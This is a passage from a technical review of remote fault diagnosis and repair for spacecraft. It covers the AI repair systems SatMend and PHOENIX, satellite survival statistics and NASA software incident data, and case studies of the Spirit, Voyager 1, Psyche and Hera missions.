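Much of SatMend's lead came from speed. In one constellation of 16 satellites, it finished testing all the code repairs after 55 seconds and had restored every program after 79 seconds, before the first contact ended. RepairAgent took 233 seconds to test its repairs and had to finish during the second contact. When Luo and colleagues replayed the same repairs with 270 seconds of initial contact, RepairAgent's average recovery rate rose from 62.2 to 84.6 percent and SatMend's from 91.7 to 95.8 percent.

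Luo and colleagues also tested what happens if SatMend holds back its code repairs until it has finished testing all of them. The repairs were unchanged, but fewer programs recovered in five of the six constellations. In one, the number fell from 32 to 8, and in another from 64 to 32. Starting a new session for each version also added time. They tried this in only one constellation with a broken gateway, where the number of restored programs fell from 32 to 15.

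### Five faults in 224 places

The 224 cases came from only five faults: three sets of mistakes in code, one error in working memory and one wrong setting. The simulation copied these faults across the satellites, so a model that solved one problem could restore many programs. This copying is realistic for a constellation that runs the same software on every satellite, but it makes the results weaker evidence about other faults.

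If the three sets of code mistakes were a random sample of those in satellite software, repairing all three would show with 95 percent confidence only that SatMend can repair more than 37 percent of such mistakes. Treating the 140 copies as independent tests would raise that figure to 98 percent, but it would then measure how well SatMend delivers known repairs. Only the 37 percent figure is relevant to whether SatMend could repair the next fault.

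Sharing a repair also spreads any mistake in it to every program that receives it. In one of the 64-satellite constellations, 48 programs had mistakes in their code. These programs were copies of four versions, with an average of 12 copies each. If one in 100 tested repairs contained a hidden mistake that later disabled the program, a single repair shared by 12 copies would have a 1 percent chance of disabling all of them. With 12 independently written repairs, that chance would be negligible, though the average number of programs lost would be the same.

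No repair in the experiments damaged a program that had been working. SatMend's tests before delivery and its checks on each satellite make such damage less likely, but a mistake that the tests miss can reach every satellite running that version. Operators could update one satellite first and watch it before updating the rest. The trial of delayed delivery shows how long this might delay the other repairs when contact is short. A gateway could reduce the delay by storing the repair and releasing it to the other satellites once the first had run it safely for a few hours, even with no ground station in view.

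An updater that keeps working whatever happens to the other programs is just as important. The simulation assumed such an updater, but on a real satellite a bad repair could disable it.

### On the ground or on board

SatMend's models run on the ground, where they have plenty of power, the source code and computers for testing repairs. But they can't receive new readings or send commands while the satellite is out of contact. *PHOENIX* (Islam and Moraliyage, 2026) proposes putting a small language model on the satellite to reason about faults between contacts. Once per orbit, the satellite would send a short health report, and six AI agents on the ground would turn it into tested commands within a five-to-ten-minute contact.

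In PHOENIX the agents write the commands. Luo and colleagues describe a more cautious design by Campanelli and Hiebl, in which an agent searches manuals, analyses telemetry and prepares commands in a simulated control room, but an operator has to confirm each command before it is sent.

AI models have run in orbit on the Nvidia and Google processors described earlier, but those demonstrations didn't test whether a model could diagnose or repair the satellite carrying it.

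| System | Where the diagnosis runs | Does it act or advise? | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | On board | Acts | Deep Space 1, with simulated faults |
| Livingstone2 | On board | Identifies the cause | Earth Observing-1, with simulated faults |
| s-FEAST | On board | Acts by firing thrusters | Laboratory robots and simulations |
| SatMend | On the ground | Acts by changing code, restarting programs or restoring settings | Simulated satellites |
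| PHOENIX | Both | The satellite reports and the ground agents write commands | Proposed design |
| Campanelli and Hiebl's agent | On the ground | Advises, and an operator confirms | Simulated control room |

Where a diagnosis program should run depends on how quickly the fault does damage. A craft about to hit a comet needs an answer within seconds, so the program has to be on board. A fault in a file program can often wait until the next pass over a ground station, when a model on the ground can write and test a better repair. An onboard model also relies on the satellite's power supply and is exposed to the same radiation, so a single solar storm could flip the bit that causes the original error and another that corrupts the diagnosis.

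An onboard model can be useful without full control. It could choose which readings to save before a restart erases them, or rank the likely causes for the operators. For urgent problems, it could choose from a short list of reversible actions and leave writing new code to the operators on the ground. Adding more agents wouldn't necessarily make the choice safer, because models often make the same mistakes.

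### What injected faults leave untested

Experimenters need to know the right answer to judge a diagnosis, so they inject faults they understand. This tends to favour the program being tested. The false readings on Deep Space 1 matched the failures they represented, while a real broken switch might give readings that fit no state in the model. In Ragan's simulations, the real fault was among the 40 the planner considered. Luo and colleagues hid the causes from the language models, but every fault had a remedy the available tools could carry out.

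A trial that injects only the faults a program's designers expected can greatly overestimate its coverage, the share of faults it handles correctly. Suppose a program handles every expected fault, and these make up 70 percent of the faults that will occur in flight. If it also handles a fifth of the rest, its real coverage is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 76 percent, but the trial would yield an estimate of 100 percent.

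The trials also provide little evidence about faults that arise or change during diagnosis and repair. In SatMend's simulation, all the faults are present from the start. s-FEAST assumes that the fault stays the same while it is being diagnosed. In a radiation storm, a second error could change the readings during a test, and the program might then wrongly diagnose a single fault that would explain both symptoms.

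Detecting false alarms requires longer trials, because a program that wrongly "repairs" a healthy craft once a year would probably not do so in a few days of flight or ten minutes of simulation. Engineers could let the program run for months without the power to act, and compare its proposed repairs with what the operators did. A separate team could also choose the test faults, including fault combinations from past missions that the program's designers had never seen.

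## What failure records of deployed systems show

Records of deployed machines can show when systems actually fail and what makes them fail, because they cover faults that occurred in service rather than faults that engineers chose to inject. But the records also have gaps, since a fault enters them only if somebody notices it, works out what happened and is willing to publish it.

### How long satellites survive

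A survival curve shows what share of a group is still working at each age. Researchers can't watch every satellite until it fails, because many are still working when a study ends and owners retire others in good condition. The Kaplan–Meier estimator allows for this by counting, at each failure, only the satellites still under observation. Suppose ten satellites are launched and one fails after a year. Three of the other nine then leave the study in working order. When one of the remaining six fails, the estimated survival drops to 9/10 × 5/6, or 75 percent. Counting two failures out of ten would give 80 percent, which wrongly assumes that the three that left would have kept working.

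In *Single versus mixture Weibull distributions for nonparametric satellite reliability*, Castet and Saleh applied this method to 1,584 satellites that reached Earth orbit between January 1990 and October 2008. They estimated that 96.9 percent survived the first year (95 percent confidence interval, 96.1 to 97.8 percent) and 96.4 percent survived the first two. About 3 percent of the satellites therefore failed in their first year and only half a percent in their second.

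Engineers often describe such patterns with the Weibull distribution, in which the share surviving to age *t* is

exp(−(*t*/θ)^β).

The scale θ stretches or compresses the curve in time. The hazard rate is proportional to *t*^(β − 1), so the shape β determines how it changes with age. If β is below 1, the hazard falls, as when hidden manufacturing defects cause early failures. If β is 1, the hazard is constant, and if β is above 1, it rises, as when parts wear out.

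The same research group published two further studies. *Statistical Reliability Analysis of Satellites by Mass Category* (Dubos, Castet and Saleh, 2009) sorted 1,444 of the satellites into classes by mass, and *Comparative Reliability of GEO, LEO, and MEO Satellites* (Hiriart, Castet and colleagues, 2009) sorted 1,488 by orbit. The last column of the table, calculated from the fitted curves, gives the share of ten years' failures that would occur in the first year. If the hazard were constant, that share would be about 10 percent.

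| Class | Satellites | Fitted shape β | First year's share of ten years' failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 kg | 415 | 0.32 | 49 percent |
| 500 to 2,500 kg | 554 | 0.60 | 26 percent |
| Over 2,500 kg | 475 | 0.68 | 22 percent |
| Low orbit (up to 2,000 km) | 882 | 0.35 | 46 percent |
| Medium orbit (about 20,000 km) | 111 | 1.63 | 2 percent |
| Geosynchronous orbit (about 36,000 km) | 495 | 0.72 | 20 percent |

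Unlike the other satellites, those in medium orbit appear to wear out, but only two of the 111 failed, and Hiriart and colleagues draw no conclusion from them.

A single Weibull curve can't model a failure rate that falls early and rises late, so it can miss wear-out when there are also early failures. Dubos and colleagues also fitted a mixture of two curves to each class, one with a falling failure rate and one with a rising rate. In their fit for satellites over 2,500 kilograms, the chance of failing is about 2.4 percent in the first year, 0.5 percent in the third and 1.4 percent in the twelfth. Geosynchronous satellites show a similar pattern, with survival falling by 2.5 percentage points in the first six years and by 5 points in the next six.

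These two examples of wear-out probably overlap a good deal, since many geosynchronous satellites are large and both studies used the same database. The geosynchronous class had only 22 failures, so a few different outcomes could have changed the late part of its curve.

Probes that leave Earth orbit also show early failures. Grile, Wagenblast and Bettinger (2025), in *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Deep Space Satellites and Launch Vehicles*, analysed deep-space missions from 1958 to 2022 and found that the failure rate for the full set of spacecraft fell as the spacecraft aged, although wear-out was the main pattern in certain subsets. They also found that reliability had improved over the decades, so a single curve fitted to the whole period may not describe any of the probes well.

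The evidence is confusing for the smallest satellites. In *Statistical analysis and modelling of small satellite reliability*, Xu, Brito and colleagues compiled records of 4,567 satellites of up to 500 kilograms, launched between 1990 and 2022, of which 149 failed. The fitted shape parameter was 0.39 for satellites of 100 to 500 kilograms and 0.53 for those of 10 to 100 kilograms, which again means early failures. It was 1.00 for satellites of up to a kilogram. For those of 1 to 10 kilograms it was 2.41, which would mean that they wear out.

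But the paper reports that 25 percent of the satellites in the lightest class and 8 percent of those in the 1-to-10-kilogram class were lost within two months. Both figures are below 0.1 percent on the fitted curves. A second fitting method gave a shape parameter of 6.53 instead of 2.41 for the 1-to-10-kilogram class. The wear-out result for these satellites deserves little weight until someone resolves the discrepancy.

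### A falling hazard without any improvement

A falling failure rate doesn't prove that individual satellites become safer with age. Suppose 4 percent of new satellites have a serious defect that gives them an average life of one year, and the other 96 percent have a constant 0.5 percent chance of failing each year. About 3 percent of the whole group fails in the first year, 1.5 percent of the survivors fail in the second, and 0.5 percent in the fifth. The rate falls only because the defective satellites drop out of the group.

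After five years without a new failure, the satellites already in orbit are probably sound, but the next batch of the same design can contain as many defective units as the last one did.

Pooling unlike satellites also obscures shared causes. Dubos and colleagues removed the Iridium communications satellites from the middle mass class because a very large number of them had failed, mostly through malfunctions of the same attitude and orbit control system. The analysis assumed that satellites fail independently, and these failures undermined that assumption. Removing the series gave a fairer picture of other satellites of that size, but it also removed the class's clearest example of a fault shared by many satellites. The owner of a large constellation therefore can't use the resulting curve to estimate how likely such a fault is.

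### When a craft most needs spare capacity

According to the fitted curve, 1.8 percent of satellites weighing up to 500 kilograms fail in their first month, which is nearly half of first-year failures. An operator who spreads engineers and ground-station time evenly over ten years will therefore be short of both when failure is most likely.

Early failures on a deep-space probe usually happen while it is still close to Earth. A month after launch, a probe on its way to Mars is typically less than a light-minute away, so operators can diagnose a fault almost as they would on a nearby satellite. If parts begin to wear out ten years later, a deep-space probe may be light-hours away, and most of the people who built it may have left the project. Designers can therefore rely on operators early in the mission, and should save spares and the most capable onboard routines for later.

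Xu and colleagues found that the electrical power system caused most early failures in small satellites, and that communications was a second main cause in later years. A satellite with either fault may never respond to its operators, however close it is. The routines that restart the radio and protect the battery therefore have to work without help from the first orbit.

These curves relate failure to age, which is only one source of danger. Satellites in Earth orbit don't land, so their records can't show how much the risk of failure rises during the few minutes when a ten-year-old probe lands.

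### Repeatable faults and faults that a retry may clear

The satellite studies count only failures that end a satellite's working life. Software anomaly reports include faults that the craft survived. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) classifies faults discovered in the onboard software of 18 JPL and NASA missions by how the faults behave.

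A Bohrbug causes the same error whenever the same conditions return. A Mandelbug seems to occur at random because it depends on timing or on a long, obscure chain of events. The deadlock that stopped Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, after thousands of clean runs on the ground, fits this description. Grottke and colleagues point out that operators may not need to correct a Mandelbug, since a retry may work.

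*Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) reports that, of 520 faults, 61.4 percent were clearly Bohrbugs and 36.5 percent were Mandelbugs, which leaves about 2 percent unclassified. Between 8 and 23 of the Mandelbugs, depending on how one reads the figures, cause errors that build up as a program runs, such as when it fails to release memory it no longer needs or lets a rounding error grow. Restarting the computer on a schedule can prevent failures from these faults.

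Weiss and colleagues call the share of repeatable faults in the NASA figures surprisingly high. Avižienis and colleagues expected most of the faults left in a large, well-tested program to be elusive, and the NASA figures suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that a spacecraft meets some conditions for the first time in flight. Even a repeatable fault can go undetected if no test reproduces the conditions that trigger it.

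Although 61 percent of the faults are repeatable, retries may be able to deal with more than 39 percent of the errors, because a single fault can cause many errors. Suppose operators learn to avoid each of the 319 Bohrbugs after it has caused one error, while each of the 190 Mandelbugs causes five errors before anyone finds it. The Mandelbugs then cause 950 of 1,269 errors, or 75 percent. To know how often a retry will help, a designer needs the percentage of errors that Mandelbugs cause, which can't be calculated from a count of faults alone.

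In *The nature of the times to flight software failure during space missions*, Alonso, Grottke and colleagues (2012) tested whether failures became rarer or more frequent during each of eight missions. They analysed Bohrbugs separately from Mandelbugs unrelated to ageing, and fitted distributions to the sequences of failure times that showed no trend. If operators fix or avoid each repeatable fault once it appears, failures from Bohrbugs should become rarer until a software update introduces new ones. Failures that depend on chance timing could continue at a steady rate for years, which would make an automatic retry more valuable as the mission ages.

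Evidence from outside spaceflight doesn't support that expectation. *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers* (Chillarege, 2011) estimated that 20 to 40 percent of the faults in a software product already in use were Mandelbugs, close to the NASA figure, but their share seemed to fall as the product aged. Chillarege warns against generalising from one product, and a product with many customers gets reports from a far wider range of conditions than a single spacecraft does.

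### What NASA found in 55 incidents

Prokop's NASA review, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 software incidents between 1962 and 2023. Spacecraft account for 31 of them, and most of the rest involve launch vehicles and aircraft, with a few well-known medical and commercial cases. The reviewers included an incident if the software behaved unexpectedly, if different software might have changed the outcome, and if the result was a death, a lost mission, lost time or money, or a significant close call.

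The error arose in code or logic in 58 percent of cases, configurable data in 16 percent, unexpected sensor input in 15 percent and commands in 11 percent. The software produced wrong output in 85 percent of cases and stopped or fell far behind in only 15 percent, so a watchdog timer would have missed most of these errors.

In some 40 percent of the incidents, the program was missing code for the situation it met. A spare computer running the same program wouldn't help, and neither would a different team's program if its specification left out the same situation. Prokop therefore argues that designers who want two dissimilar programs should give them separate requirements and tests, and worry less about using different programming languages. None of the 55 incidents came from a language, compiler, development tool or operating system.

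Errors in data and commands, which together account for 27 percent of the incidents, are easier to catch because people prepare the data and commands and can check them before the craft uses them. On a distant probe, this check is often the last chance to intervene, since a wrong command may turn the antenna away from Earth before the next one arrives.

The percentages are rough. Even if the 55 incidents were a random sample, which they aren't, the share that arose in code would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. An earlier version of the review, Prokop (2023), *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, covered 47 incidents.

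| Share of incidents | 47 incidents | 55 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output, with the software still running | 87 percent | 85 percent |
| Arose in code or logic | 62 percent | 58 percent |
| Arose in configurable data | 13 percent | 16 percent |
| Arose in sensor input or commands | 25 percent | 26 percent |
| Involved missing code | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen | 20 percent | 16 percent |

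Wrong output remained more common than silence, in nearly the same proportion. The share of incidents involving missing code rose by a third, as their number went from 14 to 22. Either all eight additional incidents involved missing code, or the reviewers reclassified some of the older ones. Prokop calls this category subjective. With hindsight, it's nearly always possible to think of a line of code that would have helped.

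### Are restarts useless?

The reviewers also judged that a reboot would have cleared the problem in only four of the 55 incidents. These involved a Patriot missile battery whose rounding error grew with running time, the first Space Shuttle while it was still on the launch pad, a regional power grid, and Facebook. None involved a spacecraft in flight. Prokop concludes that rebooting is largely ineffective against software failures.

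This seems to clash with the 18-mission study, in which over a third of the faults were of a type that a retry may clear, because the two collections contain different kinds of events. A review of notable incidents leaves out the errors that restarts fix best. If a spacecraft's computer freezes, restarts and carries on, the event may produce an anomaly report, but it would not qualify for such a review because it causes no loss or close call.

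The effect can be large. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 software errors, a restart clears 800. Only 4 of those 800 do serious harm, perhaps because the restart comes too late, but 50 of the other 200 do. Restarts work for 80 percent of all the errors, but in a review of only the 54 serious cases they would appear to work for 7 percent, which is also Prokop's result.

The example shows that the two studies are compatible, but it doesn't establish that restarts clear 80 percent of errors. Even a Mandelbug may come back after a retry, or leave damaged data behind. Finding the true figure would require counting every automatic restart on a set of spacecraft and recording what happened after each one. Alonso, Grottke and colleagues (2013) took a step toward this in *An empirical investigation of fault repairs and mitigations in space mission system software*, which examines how JPL and NASA missions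 dealt with each fault in the earlier studies, and whether the remedy depended on the type of fault.

Prokop's figure can still help with the narrower question of what to add to a spacecraft. Nearly every spacecraft can already restart its computer, and the review describes the incidents that caused harm anyway. A team would therefore gain little from a better restart, and more from a monitor that can recognise wrong output and a simpler backup that can take over.

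Survival curves have the same bias. A satellite that corrects a thousand errors and one that never has an error look the same in the data, since both are still working. The curve therefore can't show whether the low hazard after the first year reflects few faults, good correction routines or skilled operators.

### Missing causes and changing designs

A failure record may give the wrong cause or none at all. *Improving the Accuracy of Space Mission Software Anomaly Frequency Estimates* (Nikora and Balcom, 2009) describes an analysis of nearly 8,000 anomaly reports from 11 JPL missions, which put the frequency of onboard software anomalies at roughly one in 10,000 hours, or about one every 14 months. But when analysts reread a subset of the reports from one mission, they found enough software problems filed under other causes to double the number.

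Some anomalies with other causes were also wrongly recorded as software anomalies. According to a developer on one of the missions, the form's default entry for the cause was software, and people may not have changed it when they found a different cause. Nikora and Balcom trained a program on about 800 reports to sort them automatically. It recognised at least 80 percent of the software anomalies and wrongly flagged up to 20 percent of the others. If 100 reports in 1,000 concern software, such a program could flag 80 of them and 180 others, so without a correction it would count 260 software anomalies instead of 100.

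Estimates of how much software contributes to spaceflight failures differ just as widely. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* (2024) compares several studies in which software accounts for between 3 and 33 percent of failures, with most figures near 10 percent. This is partly because it is hard to decide which failures to count as software failures. An attitude control system includes sensors, thrusters and a program, and an investigation may conclude only that the system failed. Some owners publish no cause. In Xu and colleagues' data, 6 percent of failures had no known cause at one year in orbit, and 22 percent had none at five years.

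Records from testing can't fill these gaps, because the faults that testers find differ from the faults they miss. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 faults reported after release with an equal number caught earlier in the same open-source projects. The escaped faults were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often. In C and C++ programs, they also took longer to fix and required more complicated changes. None of this was spacecraft software, but a team that designs its tests around the faults it has already caught will tend to keep missing the same kinds of faults, which Cotroneo and colleagues call survivorship bias.

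Old failure records also describe designs that few companies still build. A study published in 2026, for example, can measure fifteen-year survival only for satellites launched by 2011. *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Satellites Operating from 1991-2020* (2023) found a general increase in satellite reliability over those three decades, so the oldest records may understate how well newer satellites do. The average for all satellites can also fall even while each type improves, as cheap, less reliable small craft become more common.

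### Learning from faults that did no harm

Operators of a one-of-a-kind vehicle can't wait for a large sample of losses to estimate its risk. Autosub3, a British robot submarine, was built to work beneath Antarctic ice shelves, and its operators had lost its predecessor under one in 2005. In *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (2010), Mario Brito, Gwyn Griffiths and Peter Challenor estimated the risk to Autosub3 from the 63 faults and incidents in its history, all of which it had survived. Eight experts judged how likely each one was to lead to the loss of the vehicle.

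That judgement depends on the surroundings, because floating up after a fault saves a submarine in open water but not under an ice shelf. A record of how often the vehicle had faults is therefore not enough, so the experts judge what the consequences of each fault would be.

Brito, Griffiths and Challenor then built a survival curve using distance travelled instead of time. The ordinary Kaplan–Meier calculation counts each vehicle as either lost or not, but their version can count each fault as a fraction of a loss. Suppose 30 missions reached a distance of 20 kilometres, and one of them had a fault there. If that fault were certain to cause a loss, it would multiply the survival estimate by 29/30, or 0.967. If the experts put the chance of loss under ice at 20 percent, the factor is 1 − 0.2/30, or 0.993. If they put it at 1 percent in open water, the factor is 0.9997.

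Such a curve can help operators decide how to begin a mission. Suppose it shows that 90 percent of vehicles would survive the first 10 kilometres under the ice and 85 percent would survive 60. If the vehicle travels the first 10 kilometres near the ship and enters the ice only if nothing goes wrong, its risk over the next 50 is 1 − 0.85/0.90, or about 6 percent. If it starts under the ice, its risk is 10 percent in the first 10 kilometres alone. The trial run reveals early faults while the crew can still reach the vehicle, much as the first month of a Mars flight does.

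The method makes good use of a small record, but its result depends on the experts. If one expert gives a fault a 5 percent chance of causing a loss and another gives it 50 percent, averaging their estimates hides a tenfold disagreement. A few missions can't show which expert was right. Autosub3 returned safely from its dives beneath Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in 2009, but a vehicle with a 10 percent risk of loss over a whole campaign would return nine times in ten, and one with a 40 percent risk six times in ten, so one safe return hardly favours either estimate.

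## Case reports: faults repaired from a distance

Unlike survival curves, reports on single faults describe what the operators could observe, which causes they ruled out, what they sent to the spacecraft and how they learned whether the repair had worked. Spirit, Voyager 1 and Psyche all had serious faults. Hera had none, but its operators replaced its software in flight, which carried some of the same risks.

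### Spirit: restarts that brought the error back

NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars in January 2004. On 21 January, its 18th Martian day there, its signal stopped 14 minutes before the end of a scheduled transmission. Reeves and Neilson recall in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* that the operators first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia.

They then asked for a "beep", a short radio signal that carries no data and is sent through an antenna that needs no pointing. One arrived on time, so the rover could still receive commands. A badly pointed main antenna seemed a likely cause until an orbiter passing overhead received nothing either. Spirit transmits to orbiters through a separate radio that needs no pointing, so a pointing error would not explain that silence.

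Two days after the trouble began, the operators received some telemetry from Spirit, which showed that its computer had restarted many times. The battery was low and the electronics were warm, so the rover had probably stayed on all night. It sent live readings but no recorded data, which it kept in flash memory, a type of memory that holds its contents without power. The computer loaded a different copy of the flight software at each restart, so a damaged copy was unlikely to be the cause. The most likely causes were therefore the flash memory and the software that used it.

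The fault was in a commercial file-handling program. Each time the computer started, this program built a list in working memory of the files stored in flash. Deleting a file freed its space in flash but left its entry on the list, so the list's size depended on the largest number of files each folder had ever held. One wrong setting let the list take all the free working memory. Another froze any task that requested more memory, instead of returning an error. A monitor then detected the frozen task and restarted the computer, as designed. The restart cleared the working memory, but the program rebuilt the list from the same folders and filled the memory again.

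Spirit's software waited 15 minutes before the first restart, 15 before the second and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern. These delays gave operators time to step in. Spirit restarted more than 130 times before they regained control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*. The frozen task held a lock on the file system, so the shutdown routine, which needed that lock, waited indefinitely. The operators ordered the rover to shut down and to send a beep 50 minutes later. The beep arrived, which meant the shutdown had failed. That night the battery ran so low that a protective circuit disconnected it.

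The next morning the operators sent a command that Spirit's hardware processes without the main software. The command sets a few bits that the software reads at startup, and these tell it not to use flash memory. The computer built a small, empty file system in working memory instead and started normally. The operators ordered another shutdown and asked for two more beeps. This time neither came, so the rover had shut down.

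Reeves and Neilson write that the mission might well have been lost without this reduced mode, an idea from the earlier Mars Pathfinder project. The bits reset whenever the power went off, so the operators had to send the command again every morning. Over the next 11 Martian days they tried theories on test computers, deleted files left over from the flight to Mars, and got the rover to start normally with its flash memory.

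Some of the remaining data was corrupted, so the engineers decided to erase all of the flash memory. They first put a copy of the flight software in working memory. The rover then erased the flash one small piece at a time and checked both stored copies of the software after each piece. It was commanded to stop if anything went wrong. The rover resumed its scientific work on its 33rd day.

Before Spirit landed, telemetry from a ground test had shown free memory shrinking, but nobody had analysed it. Spirit also transmitted data on its free memory during the flight, but in a format that the team's usual tools didn't read.

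New software in April 2004 removed the entries for deleted files and limited how long the shutdown routine would wait. It also made the rover enter the reduced mode automatically after repeated restarts, since these suggested a persistent fault. The team left out what Reeves and Neilson consider the correct repair, a fixed limit on the memory the file program could take. That change might have exposed other untested behaviour, and testing it would have delayed the rest of the update. Instead, the operators adopted a rule for both Spirit and its twin, Opportunity, to stop all activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes.

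### Voyager 1: moving code away from a dead chip

Spirit's operators had telemetry within two days, but Voyager 1's had to work for almost four months without any. On 14 November 2023 the craft began to send a repeating pattern of ones and zeros in place of data. Roeder (2024) explains in *Termination Shock* that the radio signal still arrived, so the craft had power and its antenna pointed at Earth. After ruling out other causes, the team traced the problem to the flight data computer, which packages readings for transmission. A restart didn't help, according to NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer*.

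The backup for that computer had failed in 1981. Hackaday's *Flipped Bit Could Mark The End Of Voyager 1's Interstellar Mission* (2024) reported that the most likely cause was a single corrupted bit. The team had fixed flipped bits before by having the craft transmit a readout of its memory and then resetting the wrong bit, but this time the broken computer was the one that would have packaged the readout. According to Scientific American's *Voyager 1's Immortal Interstellar Requiem*, the team sent about one command a week, usually on a Friday, and got the result on Sunday.

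About a dozen people worked on the Voyager project, many of them part-time, and none was a flight-software engineer. JPL assembled a team from across the laboratory and brought back at least two retired engineers, one of whom had worked on Voyager since before its launch. The team used original schematics and decades-old memos, which often showed how earlier engineers had solved a problem but not why they had chosen that solution.

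On 1 March 2024 the Voyager 1 team sent a command they called a "poke" to make the computer try different parts of its program and perhaps get around a damaged section. It didn't restore the data, but on 3 March part of the incoming signal looked different. An engineer who worked on NASA's deep-space antennas decoded it, and by 10 March the team knew it was a readout of the computer's entire memory. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*, published in April, describes the poke as a request for the readout, but NASA's March account suggests the readout was a lucky by-product.

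The Voyager 1 team compared the memory readout with one from before the fault and found that about 3 percent of the memory was corrupted. They suspected a single chip. EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* identifies it as one that stored 256 bits. The memory holds 8,192 words of 16 bits each, and every bit on the chip belonged to a different word, so losing 0.2 percent of the bits corrupted 256 words. A Hamming code could have corrected one wrong bit in each of those words, but its five check bits per word would have required almost a third more memory chips. Nobody knows whether a particle destroyed the chip or it wore out after 46 years.

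Writing the lost code back to the same place would have been useless, and no free stretch of memory was long enough to hold all of it, so the engineers split it up. Suppose a 256-word routine occupied addresses 1000 to 1255, and the free gaps are 100 words at address 3000, 90 at 5000 and 80 at 7000.

| Original addresses | New addresses | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1098 | 3000–3098 | A jump to 5000 |
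| 1099–1187 | 5000–5088 | A jump to 7000 |
| 1188–1255 | 7000–7067 | The end of the routine |

Any instruction elsewhere in the program that refers to address 1150 must now refer to 5051. If the engineers miss one, the computer will run whatever is at the old address on the dead chip.

They could not test the result. Jeff Mellstrom, who led the team, told EEJournal that no development tools, test hardware or software emulator remained, and that "verification of the code was by inspection only." But a mistake probably would not have made the craft's condition worse, because a different computer handles its commands.

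The engineers began with the code that packages engineering data, and sent it on 18 April. Two days later they received readable information about the craft's condition, the first in five months. Repairing this part first let them monitor the craft during the later repairs. NASA's *Voyager 1 Team Accomplishes Tricky Thruster Swap* reports that on 17 May they sent the commands to restore the science data. Two of the four instruments returned to normal at once, and the other two were working by 13 June, according to JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four Instruments* (2024). The team still had to resynchronize the clocks of the three onboard computers.

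### Psyche: switching to a spare fuel line

The operators of NASA's Psyche probe had a simpler remedy, because the craft carried a working duplicate of the part that failed. Psyche is on its way to a metal-rich asteroid of the same name. Its electric thrusters push it gently for months at a time by expelling charged xenon atoms.

On 1 April 2025 the pressure in the line that feeds the thrusters fell from 36 to about 26 pounds per square inch, and the craft switched the thrusters off, as it was designed to do. NASA said they could stay off until at least mid-June without affecting the craft's path.

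The operators spent about eight weeks on tests and analysis before trying the second line, although they could have tried it immediately. A falling reading can come from a leak, a blockage or a bad sensor, and if the cause affected both lines, they might have lost the spare as well. They concluded that a part inside a valve had stopped working properly and was obstructing the gas. NASA reported on 28 May that they had then switched lines and planned to leave the second line's valve open permanently so that it couldn't stick in the same way.

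Full thrusting resumed on 16 June. By then NASA was more cautious about the diagnosis, saying that the valve "may have malfunctioned." The thrusters' normal performance on the second line is good evidence that the fault was somewhere in the first, but nobody can inspect the valve. The repair didn't depend on knowing exactly which part had stuck, because the second line bypassed it.

Psyche flew past Mars in May 2026 to pick up speed, and it has been thrusting almost continuously since 28 September. JPL's *Pedal to the Metal* (2026) reports that it is on course to reach the asteroid by the summer of 2029. But it has no third fuel line, and *Psyche keeps its date with an asteroid* mentions a lingering concern that whatever damaged the first valve could eventually affect the second, which is the same type.

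### Hera: two planned restarts

The European Space Agency's Hera probe left Earth in October 2024 without its final software. If the launch had waited for the software, Hera would have missed a flyby of Mars and arrived years later at Dimorphos, an asteroid whose orbit NASA had changed by crashing a spacecraft into it. ESA's *Deep space software upgrade for Hera's asteroid visit*, published in July 2026, describes how operators installed the software from 140 million kilometres away, with signals taking nearly eight minutes each way.

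Engineers had tested the update for a year and a half, including 50 days of trials on the ground. In Bremen, they "flew" a working replica of Hera around simulated asteroids while it exchanged data with replicas of the two small satellites that Hera is to release. The installation took more than two weeks and followed the usual stages of a remote update. During that time, operators increased the contact windows to at least one a day, according to ESA's *Cruise control*.

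Hera's computer has two parallel processor streams, so one can back up the other. The operators restarted the craft twice and evaluated one stream each time. A seven-person team stood by in the control room in case the craft didn't signal on schedule, but it signaled on time after both restarts.

Restarting the streams separately is a good precaution against a bad installation or a damaged processor, but a weaker one against a mistake in a program that both run. The restarts also couldn't test the functions Hera needs most, such as steering itself near an asteroid. The operators had to rely on the replica to test those until the craft arrived.

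### What the repairs depended on

| | Spirit | Voyager 1 | Psyche | Hera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command link | Worked, but restarts interrupted it | Worked, with 45 hours between command and reply | Worked | Worked, with daily contact or better |
| Evidence of the craft's state | Timing of signals, then telemetry | Radio signal only, then a full memory readout | Pressure readings | Normal telemetry |
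| Spare capacity | Working memory in place of flash | Scattered gaps in memory | A second fuel line | A second processor stream |
| Copy on the ground | Test computers | None | Not reported | Full replica |
| Time available | Days, limited by the battery | Months, with no fixed deadline | About ten weeks | A year and a half for tests |

All four craft could receive commands, which every repair required. Spirit came closest to losing the link. A restart during a transmission could garble a command, and on the decisive morning the operators sent the same command repeatedly for more than two and a half hours.

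After Voyager 1's outage began, the team needed 117 days to obtain and recognise the memory readout, but only another 39 to write and send the first repair. A designer could have shortened the wait for the readout by including a simple way to read the memory that didn't depend on the computer being read. Spirit's team had better evidence early on because the rover started transmissions itself at set times. Each of its fault routines used its own times and data rates, so even a signal containing no data showed which routine had run.

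The craft also needed somewhere to move the lost function, but the replacement could be much worse than the original. Spirit's file system in working memory was a tenth the size of the one in flash and lost its contents whenever the power went off, but it was enough to get the rover under control.

A copy on the ground seems less essential, since Voyager 1's engineers managed without one. How much testing a repair needs depends on what a mistake could destroy. Voyager's new code went into a computer that was producing nothing useful, while Hera's went into a computer that was working well and oversees the whole spacecraft.

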